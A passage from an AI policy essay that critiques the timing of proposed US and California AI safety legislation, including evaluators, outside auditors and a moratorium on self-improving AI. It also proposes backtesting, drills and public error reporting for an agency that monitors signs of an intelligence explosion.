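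The bill's timing is a serious weakness. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, which is about as long as the worked path takes to go from full automation to a tenfold pace. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not begin until July 2028. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but if the evaluators are among the delayed measures, the Secretary would have that power long before having the information needed to use it well. Congress could easily fix this by starting the reporting duties first.

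In September, Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted the law to require them everywhere (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Because the companies would choose and pay these auditors, they would be a weaker source than the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act, but they could start much sooner.

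California may go further. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package introduced on 7 December that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers also want independent auditors stationed at the companies that build the most advanced models. A moratorium would skip to the last stage of the response. That makes sense for someone who thinks a transition is already likely, but lawmakers would still need measurements to decide when to lift the moratorium.

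### Testing the system before relying on it

The agency has no past intelligence explosions to test its rules on, but it can test them on recent history, using only the data available at each date. Under the earlier estimate, monthly scores would have had an even chance of confirming Anthropic's acceleration by about May 2026. Adding the one-month delay gives June, five months before METR published its estimate. The agency should run the same test on calmer years and count the false alarms. If it chose its thresholds after seeing the 2026 figures, it should expect the results to look too good.

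Drills test the parts of the system that data can't, such as how quickly the agency acts on a warning. Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. A simpler exercise would be to send the agency made-up readings without notice and time each step until a data centre pauses a named research job. If the decision takes six weeks instead of the two in the plan, the agency has to lower its thresholds or simplify the procedure. Some drills should include a faulty company log, to see whether anyone notices before the limits take effect.

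The agency should publish its misses as well as its successes, perhaps in a quarterly list of each indicator's false alarms, late detections and forecast errors. Sarma and colleagues propose forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which would provide a record of accuracy long before anyone knows whether a transition will happen.

Revisions should follow a fixed timetable, perhaps twice a year, so that officials can't change a definition just because an alarm is inconvenient. Each new measure should run alongside the old one for at least two quarters. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so the agency should plan a replacement for each test on the day it adopts the test.
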